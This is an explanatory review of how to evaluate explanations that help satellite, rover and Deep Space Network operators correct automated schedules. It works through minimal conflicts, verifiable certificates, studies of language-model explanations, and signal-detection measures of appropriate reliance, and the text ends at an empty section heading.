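# Testing whether explanations help operators correct automated schedules

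## Automated schedules, their operators and the explanations they are given

An automated scheduler is software that chooses which activities to carry out and when, subject to limits such as time, power and storage. Space agencies and satellite companies use schedulers to decide which places a satellite photographs, what a rover does on a given day and which spacecraft gets an antenna at a given hour. The operator is the person, such as a rover planner or a satellite mission planner, who is responsible for the schedule and its consequences. Many schedulers now come with short explanations of why an activity is or isn't in the schedule. Their designers hope these explanations will help operators understand the schedule and correct its mistakes, but only testing can show whether they do.

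### What a scheduler decides

*Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling Models* (Caleiras, Nascimento and Moniz, 2026) reviews three decades of work on scheduling satellite observations. Customers submit targets, each with a priority, an earliest start and a deadline. A satellite can observe only one target at a time, only while that target is in view, and it has to turn between observations. Under the formula most researchers use, a turn of 30 degrees (added up over the three axes of rotation) takes 25 seconds, and a turn of 90 degrees takes 52. The angles also change as the satellite moves along its orbit, so whether it can observe both of two targets can depend on when the first observation ends. Energy and onboard memory set further limits. Within these limits, the scheduler looks for the selection and timing of observations with the highest total worth.

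People decide what counts as the "highest total worth". *Weighted Fairness in Multi-User Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling* (2026) treats the objective function, the rule that ranks schedules, as separate from the satellites, the users and their requests. With everything else unchanged, the choice of rule can favour either efficiency or fairness between users. A customer may therefore lose an observation because of the rule, even though the observation was physically possible.

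Some schedulers do not search for the best total. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes one built for NASA's Perseverance rover. It places activities one by one in order of priority and never moves or removes them afterwards. The rover's computer would run the scheduler several thousand times slower than a typical laptop, so revisiting earlier choices would take too long. The team used the same method in the ground version so that planners could prepare for how the onboard version would behave.

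Some requests will fail whatever scheduling method is used. *Edge Intelligence for Satellite-based Earth Observation* (2026) identifies the excess of requests over observing capacity as the main difficulty. The Deep Space Network, NASA's set of large ground antennas in California, Spain and Australia, also receives more requests than it can meet. Johnston (2025), in *Scheduling NASA's Deep Space Network in the Artemis Era*, reports that about 50 missions share its 14 antennas, calls oversubscription inevitable and expects demand to double within a decade. Means (2023), in *The Deep Space Network overburdened and underfunded*, put the excess at up to 40% and reported a forecast of 50% by the 2030s.

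More antennas would help, but nobody would want enough to grant every request. Spacecraft sometimes bunch together in one part of the sky, and *On the Size of the Mission Suite* (2025) points out that a network with one antenna per spacecraft would then leave some antennas idle. Some refusals are normal in a well-used system, so an operator cannot conclude from a missing request alone that the scheduler made a mistake.

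### Who works with the schedule

Spacecraft teams divide their work into uplink planning, which prepares what the spacecraft will do, and downlink analysis, which establishes what it did. Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) describe how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory does both in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*. Planners for the Curiosity rover look weeks to months ahead in "strategic" planning and one to three Martian days ahead in "tactical" planning. Analysts read the telemetry, the data that the spacecraft sends back about its state. They check that the commands ran as intended and report the spacecraft's state for the next round of planning.

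Moving the scheduler onto the spacecraft changes both jobs. Planners send goals and priorities instead of timed commands. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, an earlier study of the same change, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2022) let scientists put more goals into the plan than the spacecraft could achieve and then rank them, whereas traditional teams cut the list until it fits. Nobody knows in advance exactly which of the ranked goals the spacecraft will achieve.

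The change is harder for the analysts. With a fixed command sequence, telemetry that matches the prediction is good evidence that all went well. With a scheduler on board, many different sequences of events can be correct, and small differences in the spacecraft's state can produce very different ones. The scheduler may also plan around a weakening component and so hide the weakness. Bandwidth is also limited, so the ground team may never receive all the data the scheduler used and has to work out from part of it why the scheduler acted as it did. In early user studies, Castano and colleagues found that operations went much more smoothly with an additional "autonomy engineer", someone who knows both traditional operations and the onboard software and can translate between them.

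Planners and analysts need different things from an explanation. Planners want to know what will happen if a goal is added, while there is still time to remove it. Analysts want to know why the spacecraft skipped an observation the day before.

On the Deep Space Network, the operators also compete with one another. Software first tries to resolve conflicts without deleting any mission's request. Expert schedulers then spend days editing what remains by hand, using their knowledge of the reductions each mission can accept, before the missions negotiate. Johnston writes that once the missions have agreed on a baseline schedule, any change requires the consent of every mission it affects. Another mission may therefore refuse the repair that looks best to one operator.

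### What operators can change

An operator can withdraw or alter a request. Some missions on the Deep Space Network, for example, accept a range of durations for a long contact, or allow the schedulers to split it. Operators can also adjust priorities and some constraints. Khan (2026), in *Why Not?*, lists what satellite operators can change in practice: how much forecast cloud they will tolerate, the hours at which ground stations are available, the share of storage they hold in reserve, and the priority of each order. Khan assigns a penalty to each change. The penalty is low for tolerating more cloud, since the operator only accepts a greater risk of a poor image. It is high for an extra ground contact, because other organisations have to cooperate and may lose contacts of their own.

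During planning, the operator cannot change orbits, and so cannot change the times at which a target is in view. The operator also cannot change the physical size of the memory.

The scheduler's model of the spacecraft relies on estimates, which can be wrong. Agrawal and colleagues report that activities on the Curiosity mission took on average 28% less time than the team had predicted. A scheduler using such overestimates will leave out activities that would have fitted. Reordering the priorities only changes which activities are left out, so someone has to correct the estimates.

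### Why, why not and what if

Khan groups operators' questions about schedules into three kinds: why (why did this request get in?), why not (why is that one missing?) and what if (what change would get it in?). Why-not questions are usually harder to answer by inspection. Agrawal and colleagues observe that a user can often see which constraint somebody forgot to enter when an activity is in the wrong place, but has nothing to look at when the activity is missing. Planners valued what-if questions long before anyone spoke of explainable scheduling. *Adaptive Problem-solving for Large-scale Scheduling Problems*, a 1996 case study of antenna scheduling, gives them as a reason for wanting a fast scheduler, since users could then try out alternatives while they negotiated.

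*Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) expresses such questions as constraints added to the model. The added constraint forbids a placement if the question is why an activity is there, and enforces the placement if the question is why the activity is not there. Khan likewise forces a rejected request into the model and solves the model again. If a schedule with the request exists, the answer is what that schedule loses compared with the original. Otherwise, the answer is a minimal set of constraints that rule the request out.

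For example, a satellite has 1.7 GB of free storage and three requests. Request A needs 1.0 GB and is worth 5 points, B needs 0.8 GB and is worth 4, and C needs 0.8 GB and is worth 3. Storage is the only limit. The schedule score is the total worth of the activities in a schedule, on a scale fixed beforehand.

| Requests | Storage needed | Schedule score | Fits in 1.7 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 GB | 5 | yes |
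| B | 0.8 GB | 4 | yes |
| C | 0.8 GB | 3 | yes |
| B and C | 1.6 GB | 7 | yes |
| A and C | 1.8 GB | 8 | no |
| A and B | 1.8 GB | 9 | no |
| A, B and C | 2.6 GB | 12 | no |

The best schedule that fits is B and C, worth 7.

*Why is B in it?* Forbid B, and the best schedule left is A alone, worth 5. Having B available is worth 2 points.

*Why is A not in it?* The answer uses minimal conflicts and minimal corrections. A minimal conflict is a set of requests or constraints that cannot all hold together, but could if any one were dropped. The example has two, {A,B} and {A,C}. The set {A,B,C} does not fit either, but it is not minimal, because A and B exceed the storage even without C. A minimal correction is a set of requests or constraints that can be dropped or relaxed so that the rest can hold, when no part of the set would be enough. It need not have the fewest members. The example has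 two minimal corrections, {A}, which lets B and C fit, and {B,C}, which lets A fit.

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) formally define minimal conflicts and minimal corrections for the goals of a plan, and give the rule that connects them. Every minimal correction contains at least one member of every minimal conflict, and would no longer do so if any of its members were removed. {A} meets the rule because A belongs to both conflicts. {B,C} meets it because B belongs to one conflict and C to the other. {B} does not meet it because it contains no member of {A,C}.

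So A could be in the schedule, but forcing it in would push out B and C and lower the score from 7 to 5. Khan distinguishes this case from one in which no schedule can contain the request, and an operator has good reason to do the same. If A were worth 8 points, the scheduler would choose A alone, but if A needed 1.9 GB, no priority would get it in.

With 0.1 GB more storage available, A and B would fit exactly, for a score of 9, and C would be left out. An operator who can safely reduce the storage reserve by that amount would gain 2 points. The example doesn't include the facts needed to judge whether the reduction is safe.

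Now suppose the operator learns only that A conflicts with B, which is true but only part of the answer to the why-not question. The operator wants A, decides that B can wait, and drops B, expecting to fly A and C for 8 points. But A and C together also need 1.8 GB, so the correction fails. When the scheduler runs again on A and C, it returns only A, worth 5 points. The operator therefore loses both B and C after intending to give up only B.

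Khan describes this kind of fault as an incomplete conjunction. The explanation gives some of the causes that jointly block a request and omits the rest, so a correction based on it has no effect. Something similar can happen to a rover planner who has a good explanation tool. The planner may change the constraints behind the first failure the tool reports, but Agrawal and colleagues note that the planner may then discover another cause only when viewing the new schedule.

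Listing every conflict would avoid the problem in a case with three requests, but it is impractical in larger cases because the number of minimal conflicts and minimal corrections can grow exponentially with the number of goals. One planning task that Fouilhé and colleagues built had only 19 goals but 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. Designers therefore have to choose which conflicts to show, and they may leave out the one the operator needed to know about.

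### Four things an explanation may achieve

People who call an explanation "good" may mean any of four things, and studies of explanations differ in which of them they measure.

An explanation is faithful if it states what actually determined the scheduler's output. An explanation that fits the schedule may still be unfaithful, because two schedulers can produce the same schedule for different reasons. Suppose a scheduler that works like the rover's receives the three requests with B first in priority, then A, then C. It places B, finds no room for A, and places C. The schedule is again B and C, but this scheduler did not use the points. Telling the operator that A was left out because B and C are worth more together would be false, and it would suggest raising A's worth, which would change nothing. Moving A ahead of B would get it scheduled. One way to secure faithfulness is to derive the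 explanation from the solver itself, in a form that a program can check, as Khan does. Even then, the explanation is true only of the scheduler's model. If B actually needs 0.7 GB, A and B would fit together, so an explanation that A was left out for lack of storage would be wrong about the satellite even though it is faithful to the scheduler.

An operator may also understand an explanation, and can then use it to work out something it does not state, such as what the scheduler would do with 1.8 GB.

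An explanation may lead to a better correction, meaning that the operator ends up with a better schedule than the same operator would have without it. Sometimes the operator should make no correction. If the points and the storage figure are right, B and C is the best schedule available, and an override (an operator's change to, or rejection of, what the scheduler proposed) can only lower the score. An explanation that leads the operator to override the schedule in that case does harm.

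Operators may also find an explanation helpful, satisfying or reassuring. This matters in practice because a tool that operators dislike may never be used in a control room, whatever its other merits. Castano and colleagues count users' trust among the most significant barriers to the adoption of onboard autonomy.

"A conflicts with B" does well on three of these counts. It is true, easy to understand, and short enough that it may well please a busy planner, but it led to a worse schedule. Conversely, a tool that recommended trimming the reserve by 0.1 GB without giving a reason would take the operator from 7 points to 9 but teach the operator nothing about the conflicts.

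The central question is whether operators correct schedules better when an explanation is true and they understand and like it. Designers can reasonably expect so, because an operator who knows the real causes of a problem can choose among remedies that address them. Agrawal and colleagues expected users of Crosscheck, the explanation tool for the Perseverance scheduler, to gain confidence in the scheduler and learn how to change constraints to get the schedule they wanted. But correcting a schedule also takes knowledge that no explanation of the scheduler contains, such as whether a customer will accept a delay or whether an engineer padded an estimate.

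Explanations that people find more helpful may not lead to better plans. Fouilhé and colleagues gave lay participants (people with no professional experience of the task) either a conversational explanation interface or one with fixed templates. The conversational group rated its explanations as more helpful, but the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in score. Khan's evaluation checked explanations against the scheduler's model without involving any users, and Khan writes that studies with mission operators are needed to establish whether such explanations are useful in practice.

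## Checks of explanations made without users

Researchers can test part of an explanation's quality before any operator sees it. The scheduler's model is a set of constraints, so a program can check whether the constraints in an explanation block a request, and whether relaxing them would allow the request to be scheduled. Khan designed both the explanations and their tests around this idea, for satellites that take images and later send the data to a ground station.

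### Finding the constraints that block a request

If forcing a missing request into the model leaves no possible schedule, the model now contains at least one minimal conflict, and Khan's program finds one by deletion. It removes one constraint and has the solver check whether a schedule is now possible. If not, the remaining constraints are enough to block the request, and the program discards the removed one for good. If a schedule is possible, the program puts the constraint back. It repeats this for every constraint, and those left at the end form the conflict.

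Suppose either of two satellites could take an image, but the first has no later contact with a ground station and the second has too little free storage. The model also limits how fast the satellites turn. Without the turning limit, still no schedule includes the image, so the program discards that limit. It keeps the contact requirement because the first satellite could take the image without it, and it keeps the storage limit because the second satellite could take the image without that. These two constraints together block the request.

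The solver identifies constraints only by index numbers, which mean nothing to an operator, so Khan labels each constraint with one of eight categories: visibility, deadline, cloud, storage, downlink (sending data to the ground), timing, energy and policy. The operator then reads, for example, that the storage capacity at a certain time and the downlink requirement of a certain pass together rule out the request. The labels also let the program merge storage limits at successive moments into one storage problem. Khan allows other software to reword the result afterwards, but not to add claims.

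Deletion can only find constraints that are in the model. Khan's scheduler drops some possibilities, such as passes with too much forecast cloud, before it builds the model. If a request has one cloudy pass and one pass with too little storage, deletion would find only the storage limit, unless the program first added the cloud limit to the model as a constraint. Accepting more cloud might have been the easier remedy.

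### What the program checks

Khan calls the finished explanation a certificate because a program can verify it. A certificate is *sound* if its constraints all belong to the model, together make the request impossible, and are each necessary to do so. It is *minimal* if no smaller part of it would block the request. It is *stable* if the program produces the same certificate when the solver starts from a different random seed. It has *counterfactual validity* if the request can be scheduled after someone changes what the certificate lists and reruns the full scheduler.

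Perfect scores for soundness and stability are to be expected because, as Khan notes, both follow from how the algorithm works. Checking them is a way to catch programming errors. The stability test also varied only the seed, which does not affect whether a schedule exists. The order in which the program tries deletions can affect the result more. In the earlier storage example, with its conflicts {A,B} and {A,C}, a program that tries deleting B first ends with {A,C}, and one that tries C first ends with {A,B}. Both certificates are sound and minimal, but they would direct an operator to different requests.

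### The test with three radar satellites

Khan built one test case with three radar satellites, ten requests and a period of 12 hours. The orbits were real, but Khan allowed the satellites to send data only to a station on Svalbard, in the Arctic. Two of the satellites never come within reach of it. The third flies close to the poles and has four contacts with the station. Free storage at the start was 1.6 GB, and each request needed 1.8 GB. The scheduler accepted one request and left out two in favour of requests with higher priority. No schedule could include any of the other seven.

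The seven certificates listed 15 constraints in total, with at most three each. All 15 passed the soundness check. For each certificate, Khan then changed a copy of the case, adding storage where the certificate listed storage and a contact where it listed a missing downlink. All seven requests became schedulable. Eight runs with different seeds gave identical explanations.

Producing the seven certificates took less than half a second. In larger synthetic cases with 200 requests, a single certificate took about 11 seconds and the full set took 14 minutes, although the work could be split across several computers.

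Khan also wrote a comparison method to represent software that explains a finished schedule without access to the solver. It examines each pass on which a satellite could fulfil the request, and reports only what blocks the pass with the fewest obstacles. For two of the seven requests, it reported both storage and a missing downlink, although storage was the only cause. For three others, it reported only the missing downlink, although storage and the downlink were joint causes. Its explanations matched the certificates for the remaining two.

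One weakness of the comparison is that it treated the certificates as the correct answers, so the other method could at best match them. For the two false causes, at least, the correction test provides separate evidence. Adding storage got both requests into the schedule, which shows that the missing downlink was not blocking them. Khan's argument that storage alone proves the requests impossible is not enough to rule out the downlink, because two constraints can each block a request independently, and then both must be removed.

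The comparison method was also weak. Khan concedes that a version that inspected every pass would name fewer false causes. In this case, that version would presumably also report the missing downlink on one type of satellite and the lack of storage on the other, which is the information the operator needs, even if it could not prove that the two causes are jointly necessary. An explanation in the form of arguments can also be tied to the model. In *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling (Full Paper with Proofs)*, Čyras, Letsios and colleagues (2018) constructed sets of arguments that match the feasible schedules one to one, for the problem of finishing a set of jobs as early as possible.

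Khan designed the single test case to produce joint causes, so the failure rates (two in seven and three in three) don't measure how often operators would meet such faults. Khan also has a commercial interest in the result. According to Satcoms Innovation Group's *Meet the Member Series* (2026), Khan founded Serana AI, which is building a planning platform for satellite operators and has filed a provisional patent based on this method. This is no reason to doubt the reported numbers, but it would be good for someone else to repeat the comparison on operational schedules.

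### Does a partial diagnosis lead to a useless correction?

Khan considers the missing joint cause the more serious of the two faults. But the three requests in the test do not support the claim that a correction based on a partial diagnosis has no effect. Either type of satellite could handle each request, and Khan reports that removing either obstacle makes the request schedulable. An operator who knew only about the missing downlink could arrange a contact for one of the first two satellites, and the request would be scheduled.

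The operator would lose the choice between freeing storage and adding a contact. By Khan's figures, the third satellite was only 0.2 GB short of storage, and freeing that much might take far fewer resources than an extra contact.

The other fault could make a correction fail in Khan's test. When storage was the only cause, an operator might see the missing downlink in the explanation, arrange a contact and stop there. Storage would still block the request, and the contact would be wasted.

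The difference depends on where the obstacles lie. If a request has two possible routes into the schedule, with one obstacle on each, the two obstacles form one minimal conflict and clearing either is enough. If a request has only one route, with two obstacles on it, each obstacle blocks the request by itself. There are then two minimal conflicts, and the operator has to resolve both. The storage example, in which dropping B alone did not help, is a case of the second kind.

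Khan's certificates can also be partial diagnoses in such cases, because deletion stops after returning one conflict. Khan writes that removing any one constraint in a certificate makes the request schedulable, but this holds only if the request has no other conflict. For operators who want to know what to change, Khan proposes a separate search for the lowest-cost set of changes that would make the request schedulable, followed by a run of the full scheduler to confirm that they work. The experiment did not test this search. Khan derived the seven corrections from the categories in the certificates, without weighing the corrections' costs.

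A partial diagnosis may waste an operator's effort, hide an easier remedy or do no harm. A planner who knows that a satellite has spare storage may think of using it without prompting. Another may ask for a contact, be refused and give up on the request. Only a study of what operators do after reading the explanation can show which outcome is more common.

### Argumentation, knowledge graphs and language models

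Cheyenne Powell and Annalisa Riccardi, of the University of Strathclyde, have worked on explaining satellite schedules since 2021. According to Khan's summary of their early papers, they argued for such explanations in 2021 and in 2022 proposed using argumentation, which sets out the reasons for and against each action.

In *Explaining AI Decisions in Autonomous Satellite Scheduling via Computational Argumentation*, Powell and Riccardi (2024) explained choices in a schedule of 9,000 actions that a machine-learning system had produced. They gave each condition, such as available power or access to a ground station, a positive or negative weight, and added up the weights for each possible action. Each of the three scheduled actions they examined had a higher total than its closest alternative, so they concluded that the system had chosen well. They do not mention any participants.

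The paper's figures show why this is weak evidence. In the first example, the scheduled action scores 4.01 and the alternative scores 2.12. The weights for power, the mission goal, the image in memory and the ground station are the same for both. Almost all of the difference comes from the probabilities that the scheduler gave the two actions. Each probability counts twice, as support for one action and as an attack on the other. The scores therefore reflect the scheduler's preference without giving a reason for it.

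The third example contains a slip that an automatic check could have caught. Under the paper's rules, a target that is out of view gets a weight of −5, enough to cancel all support. The example uses −1, so an impossible action gets a positive total.

In *Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs for Explainable Satellite Scheduling* (2023), Powell and Riccardi stored a schedule in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The language model GPT-3.5 turned an operator's question into a database query and then wrote an explanation from the results. They tried three questions and judged the answers themselves. The model needed four to eight attempts to produce a query that ran.

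One of the answers judged correct is wrong about why the satellite was processing images at certain times. It lists daylight and the absence of a ground-station contact among the necessary conditions, but the rules in the prompt require only enough memory and an unprocessed image. Checking the answer against the model would have revealed the error.

Powell and Riccardi (2025), in *Generating textual explanations for scheduling systems*, tested language models on a larger scale, but with standard factory-scheduling problems rather than satellites. They gave GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1 ten schedules and asked 15 types of questions, such as whether two jobs could swap places or a job could take longer. An algorithm worked out whether the change was feasible and compared the result with the model's yes or no. Other programs scored the wording.

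| Measure | GPT-4 | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct yes or no | 59% | 35% |
| Completeness (0 to 1) | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Similarity to reference answers (0 to 1) | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Similarity between repeated answers (−1 to 1) | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time. The algorithm also didn't use the reasons, so a correct "no" with a false explanation counted as correct. Both models are old, and newer ones may well do better. The more lasting lesson is that the wording scores hardly differ between a model that was right 59% of the time and one that was right 35%. "Completeness" measured whether the answer mentioned the jobs and machines in the question and used similar words, which a wrong answer can also do. Powell and Riccardi wrote the reference answers themselves, and this study had no participants either.

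The later work uses the same kind of measure. *Question answering over knowledge graphs for explainable satellite scheduling* (2025), a journal paper that develops the 2023 approach, evaluates answers for correctness, validity and linguistic quality. *Explainable AI in satellite scheduling* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the same research, lists accuracy, comprehension and language quality. In the factory-scheduling study, "comprehension" meant how well the language model handled the question, not whether a reader understood the answer.

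The solver can also do the reasoning, with a language model used only for the wording. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) compute a minimal conflict, arrange its constraints in a graph that shows how they are related, and have a language model describe the graph. In tests on project schedules and university degree plans, the resulting texts contained more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors than texts the model wrote without the graph.

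### What such checks can rule out

Checking an explanation against the scheduler's model can expose a false cause or a suggested correction that would fail according to that model. Engineers can repeat the check automatically whenever they change the model. The check is also worth running before any study with operators, because their time is scarce. If operators make poor corrections after reading false explanations, researchers learn little about how true explanations would have affected those corrections.

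The checks cannot show that an operator will understand a certificate or choose a sensible remedy from it. Khan writes that certificates of two or three constraints are small enough for operators to act on directly, but the evidence is a count of constraints, and no operator took part. Khan lists the need for studies with mission operators among the limitations.

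## What to measure: understanding, correction, reliance and trust

What a study with people can show about an explanation depends on what the researchers measure. The measured value of an explanation is the difference in outcome between people who see a schedule with the explanation and people who see the schedule alone:

measured value = average outcome with the explanation − average outcome without it

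*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines this quantity for AI advice in general and calls it the behavioral value of an explanation. Researchers have to randomize who sees the explanation. If participants could choose, the more careful ones might be more likely to read it, and researchers would attribute the effects of that care to the explanation.

The value can be negative. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which an AI helped people classify short texts. In one, people judged whether beer reviews were positive, and an explanation that gave reasons for both possible answers lowered their accuracy by 2 percentage points. A positive value can also be misleading. In the other, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that seemed to influence the AI's answer most raised their accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting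 random words raised it by 7. Much of the gain may therefore have had little to do with which words were highlighted.

Guo and colleagues recommend working out, before the study, the most an explanation could improve decisions. They compare the best decisions anyone could make from the available information with the decisions people already make unaided. If the gap is small, no explanation can help much. If every schedule in a study is already optimal, like B and C in the storage example, the study can show only whether an explanation does harm.

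### Understanding

Researchers can test understanding by asking people what the scheduler would do if something changed. The question is useful if someone with a plausible but mistaken idea of the scheduler would answer it incorrectly. In the storage example, researchers could ask whether raising A's worth to 8 points would get A included. If the scheduler ignores points and selects by priority, anyone who says yes has misunderstood it.

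Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, suggest asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it. They also suggest counting hits and false alarms as well as the number of correct predictions, which matters when one answer is much more common than the other. If a scheduler refuses nine in ten late requests, a person who always predicts a refusal will be right 90% of the time without understanding how it decides.

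Another test is to have people name the cause of a rejection. The scoring has to penalise false causes as well as missing ones, because somebody who ticks all eight of Khan's categories will always include the right one. A bigger problem is that the explanation may contain the answer. People who have just read "storage" can repeat it, while the comparison group has to work it out. Any difference between the groups then mainly reflects that one group was given the answer. It is fairer to ask about a request that the explanation did not cover.

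Good understanding and good performance don't always occur together. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated industrial process in which people could control the process well despite a limited or even wrong understanding of it. They cite another in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behaviour. They therefore advise using more than one test of understanding, and checking whether the results match performance before substituting one for the other.

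### Correction

A seeded fault is an error that experimenters put into a schedule or its model on purpose, so that they know the right correction. For example, they could set the storage figure for request B to 0.8 GB when B needs only 0.7 GB and would fit alongside A.

The experimenters can then measure the share of faults that people find and the share they repair. They should keep the two measures separate, because an operator may notice that A ought to fit but drop B to make room instead of correcting B's storage figure. That operator has found the fault without repairing it, and probably needs different help from one who noticed nothing.

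The choice of faults can decide the result. If an explanation displays storage figures and every seeded fault is a wrong storage figure, the explanation will do well. A fair set also includes faults that the explanation doesn't show, such as a missing constraint. Participants who know that a study contains faults may also search harder than operators normally would.

Time to a valid repair shows whether an explanation saves work. A program should check that the repair is valid, since a quick change that breaks another constraint is no use. The average time can mislead because it leaves out faults that people never repair. Suppose people repair two of five faults without an explanation, in 3 and 5 minutes, and four with one, in 3, 5, 9 and 11 minutes. The average rises from 4 minutes to 7, although the explanation helped people repair two more faults. Reporting the share of faults repaired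 within a fixed time avoids this problem.

The schedule score captures the worth of the final schedule, whichever correction the operator chose. Researchers can divide it by the best possible score to compare cases of different sizes. But this fraction is often high before anyone does anything. In the storage example with 0.1 GB more storage, the untouched schedule already scores 7 out of a possible 9, or 78%. If people average 7.5 without an explanation and 8.5 with one, the fractions are 83% and 94%. It is more informative to ask how much of the possible improvement they achieved:

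share of possible improvement = (score achieved − score of the untouched schedule) / (best possible score − score of the untouched schedule)

This gives 25% without the explanation and 75% with it. The formula doesn't work when the untouched schedule is already the best, because no change can improve it.

Researchers must calculate the best possible score from the true figures, because the scheduler's own model contains the seeded fault. For a large problem, the best schedule may be unknown, and researchers then have to use the best one found so far. The score also covers only what the experimenters included, so it may not reflect whether other missions would agree to the repair.

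Hoffman and colleagues propose a related measure, "correctability", which is how easily a user can bring a system's output into line with the facts or with the user's own judgement. For a scheduler, it is better to count only corrections that bring the schedule into line with the facts, because a tool that lets operators quickly impose a mistaken judgement doesn't produce better schedules.

### Appropriate reliance

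Appropriate reliance means accepting the scheduler's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires testing operators on both sound and faulty schedules. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance on AI advice. The most common measure, used in 16 of them, was the accuracy of people's final decisions. Eight studies recorded how often people agreed with the AI, and eight recorded how often they changed their minds after seeing its advice.

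An example with 20 schedules, 5 of them faulty, shows why these measures are not enough. Without explanations, people correct 2 of the 5 faulty schedules and needlessly change 3 of the 15 sound ones, so 14 of their 20 decisions are correct. Someone who accepted every schedule without checking it would get 15 right.

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, treats the two kinds of schedule separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. For schedules, the definitions are:

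hit rate = faulty schedules corrected / all faulty schedules

false-alarm rate = sound schedules needlessly changed / all sound schedules

sensitivity d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. A d' of 0 means people are as likely to change a sound schedule as to correct a faulty one. A higher d' means they are better at telling the two apart.

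People can also differ in how readily they intervene. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions by language models about when to act, gives the usual formula for this:

criterion c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

A positive c means that people are reluctant to intervene.

Now suppose that other groups see the same 20 schedules with explanation X or explanation Y.

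| | No explanation | Explanation X | Explanation Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty schedules corrected | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Sound schedules needlessly changed | 3 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Hit rate | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Sensitivity d' | 0.59 | 1.68 | 0.51 |
| Criterion c | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correct decisions | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

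Explanation X helps people correct two more faults than they would without an explanation, and doesn't lead them to change any more sound schedules. Explanation Y helps them correct one more fault but also leads them to change three more sound schedules, so they intervene more without getting better at telling faulty schedules from sound ones. If a study counted only corrected faults, Y would look like an improvement.

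People without an explanation could get almost the same result as Y's users just by being more suspicious, which a supervisor could perhaps achieve with a single instruction. If their d' stayed at 0.59 and their criterion fell to 0, the theory predicts that they would correct about 62% of the faults and change about 38% of the sound schedules.

In this example, a hit requires a successful repair, so changing a faulty schedule in the wrong way counts as a miss. Researchers can also calculate d' for noticing faults, and the two values may differ. Some researchers use the opposite coding; *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. If every override of a faulty schedule also repairs it, both codings give the same d'.

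The formula fails for a person who corrects all five faults, because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, uses the common remedy of adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Five of five becomes 5.5 of 6, and three of 15 becomes 3.5 of 16, giving a d' of about 2.16. An alternative measure, A', avoids the problem. It ranges from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination, according to *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025).

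Five faults are still a small sample with either remedy. If the people without explanations had corrected three faults instead of two, their d' would have been 1.09 instead of 0.59. The gap of 0.08 between no explanation and explanation Y is therefore far too small to show that Y made discrimination worse.

#### The costs of the two errors

Which result an operator should prefer depends on the harm each kind of error does, as well as on sensitivity. People without explanations miss three faults and make three needless changes, while people with Y miss two faults and make six needless changes. Y is therefore better than no explanation if one missed fault is worse than three needless changes. If a missed fault loses 10 points and a needless change loses 1, the total loss is 33 points without an explanation and 26 with Y. If a missed fault loses only 2 points, the totals are 9 and 10. Explanation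 X does better than both however the errors are weighted, with losses of 13 and 5 in these two cases.

The answer also depends on how common faults are. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to calculate the best criterion from the frequency of the signal, the sensitivity, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. A study needs many faulty schedules to measure the hit rate, but faults may be much rarer in real schedules, so an explanation that looks worthwhile in the study could prompt too many needless changes in the control room. Suppose only 5 in 100 schedules are faulty and the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. Y would then prevent one missed fault for every 19 additional needless changes.

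#### Measures that start from the operator's own decision

People may accept a good schedule because they would have made the same choices anyway, so some researchers ask for a decision before showing the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that use this first decision. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their right answer when the AI is wrong.

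An explanation can make people more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to reject wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to adopt correct advice more often than explanations that only listed the important features. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made the advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

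Both measures are hard to use with schedules, since few operators have time to build a whole schedule before looking at the scheduler's. Researchers could instead ask operators to choose between a few competing requests before showing them the scheduler's choice, but this would make the task less like their normal work, in which they see the proposed schedule first.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates why results for right and wrong advice should be reported separately. Adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations had a similar effect on people's willingness to follow right and wrong advice, and following more of both raises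 the overall figure whenever most of the advice is right.

### Situation awareness and workload

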